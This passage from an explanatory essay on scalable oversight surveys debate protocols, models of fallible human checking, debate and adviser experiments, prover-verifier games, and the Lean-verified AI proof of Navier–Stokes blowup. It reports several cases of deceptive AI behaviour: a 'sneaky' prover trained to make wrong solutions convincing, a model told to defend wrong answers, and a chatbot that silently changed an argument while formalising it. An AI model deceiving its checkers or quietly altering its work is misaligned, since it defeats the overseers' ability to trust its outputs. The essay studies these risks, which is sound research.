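They also defend the restriction on its merits, arguing that when the parts of an argument are imprecise human judgements, people should distrust any conclusion that depends on getting all of them exactly right. This is persuasive for a literature review but less so for mechanics, where a careful person can be almost certain of every step and the conclusion may need all of them.

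### Whether this solves the problem

On LessWrong, Barnes doubted that the protocol should change anyone's view of the problem much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank her for probing the stability requirement. They say in one place that they mitigate the problem and in another that they circumvent it.

How far the two sides disagree depends on whether the concern is dishonest arguments or honest ones. The soundness theorem answers, at least in theory, the worry that a dishonest debater can win with a flaw nobody can find. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and premise 5, that false conclusions don't get equally convincing certificates, holds on average. But Barnes and Christiano also found that honest arguments can be long and depend on many steps at once. If an honest argument needs all 30 of its steps, ρ is 30 and the protocol saves nothing. For arguments like that, premise 4, that the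 system can find an acceptable certificate, is no safer than before, and Barnes's caution seems right.

Testing a copy of Alice on planted problems, whose answers Bob already knows, could in principle let him trust some of these arguments, as described earlier. The test measures whether she can answer her subclaims, so it works however the conclusion depends on them. Suppose Bob gives the copy a number whose factors he knows and asks which of 24 intervals contains the smaller one. A copy that can only guess has a 1 in 13,824 chance of being right three times in a row, while one that can locate factors will always pass. An honest Alice could therefore earn trust for an argument that needs all 24 subclaims.

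Prover-estimator debate has the advantage that Bob never has to invent a convincing problem. He could make one for factoring by multiplying primes, but it is hard to see how he could make one for forecasting a new tax's effect on employment, because he would need a realistic economy in which he already knew the answer.

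## How well people check arguments step by step

The protocols described so far reduce the number of steps a person has to judge, but most treat the person's judgement of a step as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models the verifier as a person who sometimes gets a check wrong.

### Fifty steps at 98 per cent

A person questions a language model about a claim and checks the details it supplies. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected.

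Suppose a true argument has 50 steps, and a checker judges each one correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 pass is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the checker rejects a sound argument almost two times out of three. If one step were false, the argument would pass only if the checker missed that step and made no mistake on the other 49, which happens about 0.7 per cent of the time. This checker has very good soundness and poor completeness. To accept the sound argument nine times out of ten, they would have to judge each step correctly about 99.8 per cent of the time. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the figure is about 99.999 per cent.

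The checker could recheck any step they reject, and reject the argument only if the step fails both times. If the two checks are independent, the sound argument now passes 98 per cent of the time, and the checker still catches a flawed step 96 per cent of the time. The checker has to recheck about one step in 50. But this only helps with slips of attention. A checker who doesn't understand a step, or whom the prover has misled about it, will probably make the same mistake twice.

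Zhang and colleagues describe each check with two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case every botched check counts as a pass, so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

These limits multiply over several checks. A true claim survives each check with probability at least *ac*, where *a* is the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer, and these lower limits multiply too. The overseer's tolerance for accepting false claims sets a minimum number of checks, and their tolerance for rejecting true ones sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum is larger than the maximum, and then the limits can't guarantee that any number of checks will meet both tolerances.

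In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If the schedule has a conflict, checking one random requirement might find it only one time in 100. An organiser who carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. If the other 10 per cent of checks wrongly report a failure, a good schedule has less than one chance in a quadrillion of passing all 332. Checking each requirement once would be less work, but on the same assumption a good schedule would pass only about once in 38,000 attempts.

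### Several small checks or one large one

People often find a small check easier than a large one, so dividing the work might make up for the extra chances to fail. To study this, Zhang and colleagues model a person's reliability on a check as

*c* = *f* · e^(−ℓ/*r*).

Here *f* rises with effort and expertise, ℓ is the load, meaning how much the person has to read and keep in mind, and *r* rises with expertise. If the total effort is fixed, splitting a large check into *n* small ones leaves less effort for each. The person is then more likely to get all the small checks right than the one large check only if the small ones have a lower combined load, by more than

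*r* · ln(*f*_large / (*f*₁ × … × *f*ₙ)).

This condition concerns only the risk of rejecting true claims. The small checks have a clear advantage if they meet the overseer's targets for both kinds of error and the large check misses one of those targets.

Their worked case is Freivalds's method for checking a matrix product, here with 20 × 20 matrices. The overseer wants to accept a wrong product at most 5 per cent of the time and a right one at least 90 per cent of the time. The person can multiply the matrices directly or run several random checks, each of which misses an error half the time at worst. With the values that Zhang and colleagues assume for effort, load and expertise, the limits are:

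| Method | Accepts a wrong product, at most | Accepts a right product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random checks | 1.6% | 89.4% |

Five random checks are the only option that meets both targets. Direct multiplication is an exact test, but the person makes a mistake up to 6.2 per cent of the time, and in the worst case assumed here, every mistake leads to a false acceptance.

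The advantage of splitting an argument depends on the assumed loads. If direct multiplication has half the load, its limits become 3.4 and 96.6 per cent, and a single check meets both targets. Zhang and colleagues call the values illustrative and say that nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably. The model therefore can't yet be used to predict when splitting an argument will help, though it does explain how it could.

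### Language models as stand-in checkers

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model (the prover) defended an answer and another (the checker) questioned it. The simulations show whether a weaker model's acceptance is a sign that an answer is right, but they don't test the theorems, because the checker ran no prescribed checks and followed no threshold rule. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a more difficult test. The table counts the first answers that the checker accepted and the prover never changed.

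| Prover and checker | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

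Haiku separated right answers from wrong ones well on GPQA, but on HLE, with the same prover, it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to test difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

In a further test on GPQA, they instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 defences. It accepted 18 when the instructions added that the checker was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, but this difference may be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15 per cent for Sonnet's honest mistakes. Seven honest mistakes are too few to be sure, but a likely reason is that Sonnet makes them on questions that are also hard for Haiku. If so, tests with deliberate lies on randomly chosen questions will make a checker look better than it is.

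### Early experiments with people

In the most literal test of step-by-step checking, in 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought showed each judge only one step of an argument, then combined the judgements. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method could flag some invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This result is consistent with the arithmetic of the 50-step argument.

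Later experiments mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 both found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. In the 2023 study, many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

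In both studies, though, the debaters' main advantage was that they could read a story hidden from the judge. Giving the judge the story would have removed most of that advantage. An overseer who has all the documents but can't follow the reasoning is in a different position.

Results on written help from models were mixed as well. Zhang and colleagues cite 2022 work by Saunders and others, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Explanations may save time because they persuade people to skip the checking.

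### Debate without hidden documents

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on the difference in ability between Claude Opus 4.5, which played both debaters, and people who weren't experts, instead of giving the debaters hidden text. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

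The 507 participants were split between debate, a single adviser and several kinds of group discussion, and each judged one case. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. This belief made them more likely to choose the wrong answer to the specific question.

Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. Its correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and 92 coin tosses produce at least 53 heads about one time in eleven. This is decent evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, but much weaker evidence that they could reliably tell which side was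 right.

Judges who were more confident were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, and 61.3 per cent of them were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74 per cent were right. An overseer could discard the less confident verdicts, but a threshold of 85 left only about 28 per cent of the judgements, and a quarter of those were wrong.

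Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the individual judgements and counted votes, group accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. In groups that discussed the debate afterwards, accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent after it.

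Votes help only if the voters don't all make the same mistakes, and similar judges may also talk each other out of the truth. Carro and colleagues saw this in panels of seven language models, after planting a true belief in some judges and a false one in the others. When every judge was a copy of the same model, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those with the false belief switched to it only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. This matters for plans to replace human judges with many copies of one model.

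### An adviser who is usually right

An overseer may not see a debate, and will usually know which answer the system prefers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with 192 people and an OpenAI language model. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its own answer was right for exactly three of the four questions.

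People's accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent after they talked to the model. The model's answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by copying them. People also moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong, about half as far as when it was right on the log-odds scale that Recchia and colleagues used.

Each person saw one question that the model answered wrong, for a total of 192 cases. People reached the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person had gotten the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. So careful questioning exposed the model's mistake in about one case in five, even though the instructions had taught people specific ways to question it.

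Half the participants first read arguments from the model for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, but the overall benefit wasn't statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that they did better than the others when the model was wrong. However, the probabilities they gave were less accurate. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

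### Missing steps

Someone who checks an argument one step at a time judges only the steps that are stated, and so may overlook a missing premise. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports experiments in which people and language models looked for three kinds of error in a chain of reasoning: a contradiction, an invented fact and a missing premise. Missing premises were the hardest for both groups to spot.

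How well models detect missing premises depends heavily on what they are told to look for. They detected 31 per cent when given a general instruction to find errors and 79 per cent when given a list of error types, and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of sound chains in both cases. When told to look for missing premises specifically, they detected 90 per cent but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. This is the same trade-off as in Zhang and colleagues' model, but for one check instead of a series.

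A better layout may make checking somewhat easier. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary written reasoning with interactive versions on grade-school maths problems. People scored higher with the interactive versions for most types of error, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any single type. The problems were easy enough that most adults could solve them unaided.

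### Training the prover to write for the checker

Developers can also change the prover. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI to write solutions that a smaller model could check. By legibility they mean that a reader accepts correct solutions and isn't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones, so the term covers both completeness and soundness. The training repeats two stages:

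1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The next verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier provers, so it learns to catch tricks that worked before.

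Kirchner and colleagues then had people check the solutions in limited time. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions correctly more often, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. A prover trained only for correct answers became very accurate but hard to follow. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on those from the prover trained against the small model.

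People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. The same method taught the model both to help hurried readers and to deceive them. This bears on premise 5, that false conclusions don't get equally convincing certificates. A checker's reliability depends partly on what the developers rewarded the prover for, so a rate measured with one prover may not hold for another.

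The helpful prover also lost accuracy in becoming clearer. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that it was 60 per cent accurate, against 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax, a term they take from their co-author Leike. Irving and colleagues had worried that debate might cause a similar loss.

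Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solver's reasoning so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translator 56.9. Kim and Lee's version of the original method scored 22.3 per cent with the same base model. That model was much weaker than the one Kirchner and colleagues had used.

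The translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong answers, which here make up 43 per cent of the total. Training penalises it for making those unusually convincing, but this again requires problems with known answers. Kim and Lee say the translated solutions became shorter and better organised, but they didn't test them on people. They also concede that their version of the original method may have done badly for another reason, because it gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution.

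### What happens as the gap grows

Most of these experiments used a single prover, so they measure how well people check arguments at only one size of gap. Work comparing different gaps suggests that checking gets harder as the gap grows, with one important exception.

Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the single adviser. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, even when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, so the judges' accuracy fell. In debates, however, stronger debaters helped weaker judges. A more capable adviser seems to make checking harder when it argues alone and easier when it faces an equally capable opponent, at least if the judge can rely on quotations from a text.

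Debate may only slow the decline in oversight as systems grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. For a given gap between the overseer and the system in Elo rating, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess, the overseer succeeded most often in debate. But the overseer's success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

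A judge may also be too weak to benefit from a debate. In Carro and colleagues' tests with language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. All three small open models got worse, though the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. These models differ in much more than ability, so the results are only a rough indication of what a wider gap in ability does.

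Teams of people and AI systems show a similar pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. When people were better than the AI system at a task, the team usually beat both. When the system was better, the team usually did worse than the system alone. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They concluded that people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

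None of these studies measured how often people misjudge single steps of a long argument as the prover becomes more capable, the number most needed for Zhang and colleagues' model. An average error rate wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee has to hold even against a prover that answers accurately but presents the evidence confusingly. Zhang and colleagues propose a study with three groups given equal time. One would review the whole claim at once, another would check separate pieces of evidence from a fixed set, and the third would request those pieces from the model.

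To score how well people check arguments, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. This makes it hard to test people on conclusions that no person could have reached, which were the original worry. Mathematics is the main exception, because a program can confirm a formal proof even when nobody understands it.

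## Machine-checked proofs that people struggle to follow

In September 2026 mathematicians received a proof that a program had verified. Hardly anyone doubted the conclusion, but experts said they had learned little from reading it. Overseers might one day get proofs like this from a system more capable than they are.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter instead of molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth. Its official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. Under statements A and B flows stay smooth, while under C and D they can break down.

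On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward, getting thinner and faster, until its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The force and the fluid's energy stay finite throughout.

OpenAI gave the different statements to separate groups of AI agents that could run code and message each other. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, took about 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. The manuscript has 166 pages, so at 1,000 tokens a page, the search produced almost 800,000 times as much text. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean. Premise 1, that checking is easier than finding, held by a wide margin in this case.

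The manuscript was much less successful as an explanation. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the result but could hardly read the paper. Their confidence came mainly from Lean. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said "the paper is not written for humans" and complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The day after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink had told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

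Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had run into the same problem on a smaller project. They had used language models to prove a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August, but that Buckmaster called the first version he received the most horrendous proof he had ever read. According to Scientific American, the pair then began working through it step by step to rewrite it for other researchers. When news of their progress reached OpenAI, the pair published early, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, calling it "AI slop".

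In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow observed that mathematicians now use Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. Some of the difficulty of these papers therefore comes from the rush to publish rather than from the mathematics.

### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small part of the program, the kernel, checks every deduction against fixed rules of logic, so a reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof or even look at it. But the reader still has to examine three things:

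- **The statement.** Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the code. A person has to confirm that this is the theorem they wanted.
- **The definitions.** The words in the statement mean whatever the code defines them to mean.
- **The axioms.** Anyone can add an assumption to a Lean file, including the theorem itself, and the keyword "sorry" lets a proof skip a step. Lean can list what a theorem relies on, and most mathematics needs only three standard axioms.

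*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how a definition can change meaning when it is written in Lean. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers, and *r* as 1/(*n* + 1). No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution, so *r* is undefined. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, *n* is therefore 0 and *r* is 1, and Lean accepts a valid proof that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1, even though the textbook's *r* doesn't exist.

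OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that contains the Lean code, describes the main theorem in one sentence: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A reader has to check that "smooth", "solution" and "bounded energy" mean the same in the code as in the Clay Institute's description. "Smooth" is especially important because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced a breakdown by 2023 in a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, so a definition that accidentally allowed rough forces could have made the problem much easier. The repository also has instructions for Comparator, a tool that checks whether a Lean proof establishes a separately written statement using only permitted axioms.

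In the comments on Fortnow's post, one reader thought a wrongly encoded statement was a more likely problem than a bug in Lean, since the known bugs seemed to matter only for proofs designed to exploit them. Another thought a swarm of AI agents might find and exploit such a bug. That worry is reasonable if the prover may be dishonest, but checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel would make this much harder.

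For a single famous theorem, the part that people must read is short and many experts will read it. But the reading grows with the number of statements. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta said it had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Comparing 45,000 declarations with the originals, at five minutes each, would take one person nearly two working years.

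### Does the Lean proof match the manuscript?

In October, news reports said that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. The claim comes from Bastounis and colleagues, who compared two estimates in the manuscript with the closest Lean theorems. They showed GPT-6 Astra's comparisons of the two versions and said that checking the examples by hand was delicate and very time-consuming.

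One of the estimates concerns an equation *N*φ = *F*, where *F* is a known smooth function and φ is the solution. Let ‖*G*‖ₘ be the largest value that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The two versions are:

- Manuscript: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ *C* · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ *K* · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of *F*.

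In a short argument, the manuscript writes *F* as a sum of waves with frequencies *k*. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are controlled, the waves' amplitudes shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4). Solving the equation reduces this decay by one power of the frequency and taking *m* derivatives reduces it by another *m*, which leaves (1 + |*k*|)^−3. In two dimensions, these terms have a finite sum. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses a sum with an exponent of −4. As far as this calculation goes, the manuscript's estimate is correct. Since the Lean proof reaches the final theorem with the weaker estimate, the theorem doesn't need the stronger one.

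The other estimate is part of an argument that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. The Lean proof has a different bound from the manuscript's and derives it differently. It uses a more elementary theorem in place of the standard one the manuscript cites.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the manuscript is correct, only that Lean's acceptance doesn't establish that it is. To illustrate this, they gave a chatbot a "proof" that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1 and asked for a Lean version. The "proof" used an incorrect factorisation, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The chatbot used the correct one, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. If developers ask a model to keep revising its code until Lean accepts it, nothing in that process requires the model to preserve the original argument. If the argument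 contains a mistake that can't be repaired, the model has to abandon it.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. Two differing estimates don't show that the proofs are distinct as a whole, since the Lean version may follow the same construction and do some calculations differently. Either way, Lean has checked the theorem but not the manuscript's proof of it. A reader stuck on a lemma in the manuscript can't assume it is true because the Lean code compiled. They would have to find a Lean theorem that states the same lemma, or check it themselves.

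Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text into Lean faithfully, because it would have to recognise every definition that fails to define anything. This is a worst-case result, like Wentworth's example of programs that halt, so a translator that can refuse unclear definitions may still translate a particular manuscript faithfully.

### Rewriting the proof

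Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University set out to produce a readable version. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, covered the construction of the vortex in September, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) completed the argument in November. They claim no original mathematical contribution. Their account has four main stages:

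1. Construct a collapsing vortex that almost solves the equations. If the breakdown happens at time 1, the top speed is at least *c*(1 − *t*)^(−(1 + δ)/2), where *c* is a positive constant and δ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, this lower bound rises slightly more than tenfold.
2. Identify the error. The vortex alone would need an outside force that becomes infinite, because the flow doesn't carry enough momentum in certain directions.
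3. Add small, rapidly oscillating pulses to carry the missing momentum. A pulse's velocity averages out to almost nothing, but the product of two of its velocity components doesn't. Doubling a pulse's strength quadruples the momentum it carries, and reversing its sign changes nothing, so pulses can supply momentum only in a limited range of directions. The vortex in stage 1 has to have a shape for which the missing momentum lies within that range.
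4. Correct the smaller errors that the pulses introduce, and repeat. The error that remains fades faster than any power of the remaining time near the breakdown, so a smooth force can account for it.

This gives a reader some idea of why the vortex can blow up under a smooth force, but they can't use it to check any of the proof. To do that, they need the full papers, whose tables of contents end at pages 179 and 102. The readable version is therefore at least 281 pages long, compared with 166 for the original, even though Lei and Ren simplified parts of the argument. For instance, they found a simpler model that explains how the vortex core works, and they reconstruct the pressure once in each round of corrections, while the original also did so at intermediate steps.

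Other mathematicians were already using the result in September. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) extracted the main properties of OpenAI's solution and proved that a flow with those properties would not break down if the force were analytic. Analyticity is stricter than smoothness because an analytic force's values in any small region determine it everywhere. Specialists could therefore learn from the proof within weeks, but only by doing work that the manuscript had left to them.

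By November, Lean had verified the theorem, experts broadly accepted it, and readers had a complete account written by people. The original manuscript still had no certificate of its own, and a readable account also needs checking.

### The unit distance conjecture

Four months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, another AI-generated proof had a much easier reception. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives surprisingly many. If the unit is √65 times the grid's spacing, every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance, because 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4². Replacing 65 with 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 raises the number to 32, and each further prime of the right kind doubles it. But the distance also grows, so the grid has to get bigger, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed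 power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs is at most *n*^(1 + ε) once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. The points of a square grid correspond to the complex numbers *a* + *bi* with whole-number *a* and *b*. The disproof replaces these with number systems of higher and higher dimension *d* and projects points from them onto the plane. The number of points grows roughly like *A*^*d* and the number of neighbours per point like *B*^*d*. If *A* and *B* stay fixed, each point has about *n*^(log *B* / log *A*) neighbours, a fixed power of *n*, which Erdős thought impossible. The hard part is finding suitable number systems in arbitrarily high dimensions, which number theorists had worked out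 how to do in the 1960s.

Mathematicians quickly understood this proof and rewrote it. Its main idea was unexpected, but its hardest ingredient was a theorem number theorists already knew and could cite. They had been missing a connection between two subjects, whereas readers of the Navier–Stokes proof were missing the whole construction. Lei and Ren's first part assembles the vortex from at least eleven intervals, each with its own estimates, and repeatedly restores five integral conditions that earlier steps disturb. All of this has to work at once, so a reader can't gain confidence in the proof by sampling a few pages.

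The comparison is limited because the proofs come from different fields and OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes manuscript three days after its agents found the proof, with rivals close behind. A better-written first version might have been easier to follow. But Lei and Ren were writing for readers and still needed more than 280 pages, which suggests that much of the length comes from the method of proof.

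### The first version as a measure

Like the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, the Navier–Stokes manuscript may be far from the shortest proof. Page count is also a poor measure of how hard a proof is to follow, since filling in missing steps makes a proof longer but easier. Grigori Perelman's papers proving the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, came to about 70 pages, and John Morgan and Gang Tian's account of the proof is a book of more than 500. Mathematicians nevertheless learned a great deal from Perelman's methods. A later proof of the Navier–Stokes result might use a new concept that removes most of the estimates, much as the right definition shortened the proof of Boolos's inference, but nobody knows whether such a concept exists.

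Proofs are arriving faster than people can rewrite them. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, many with Lean versions. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that OpenAI promised better exposition in future. Even at a week each, two mathematicians working together would need nearly fourteen years to rewrite all the manuscripts. Some of the 722 may have short explanations that nobody has had time to find.

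### Conclusions that nobody can formalise

Machine checking is becoming practical for more than famous theorems. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. If a research page takes twenty times as long, formalising 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI needed 17. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the comparison is between a person's working hours and an AI system's elapsed time, but formalisation has clearly become far faster. Cook suggests using formal proofs to show that a set of security policies is consistent or that a smart contract limits someone's liability to a stated amount.

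People would still have to judge the assumptions. A formal proof might show that a tax lowers unemployment in a particular economic model, but not that the economy behaves like the model. The Navier–Stokes theorem has the same limitation because it concerns an idealised continuous fluid. OpenAI notes that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast.

For a conclusion that depends mostly on such judgements, an overseer would have only the written argument. Because Lean had checked the proof of the Navier–Stokes theorem, mathematicians accepted the result long before they understood it. Without Lean, they would have had little reason to believe the 166 pages, which experts found nearly unreadable, until someone had worked through every step. OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object illustrates the difficulty. The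 proof is 1,147 pages long, and according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee has said that it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. A policy recommendation with an argument that long might have to wait just as long, or someone would have to act on it without knowing whether the argument was sound.
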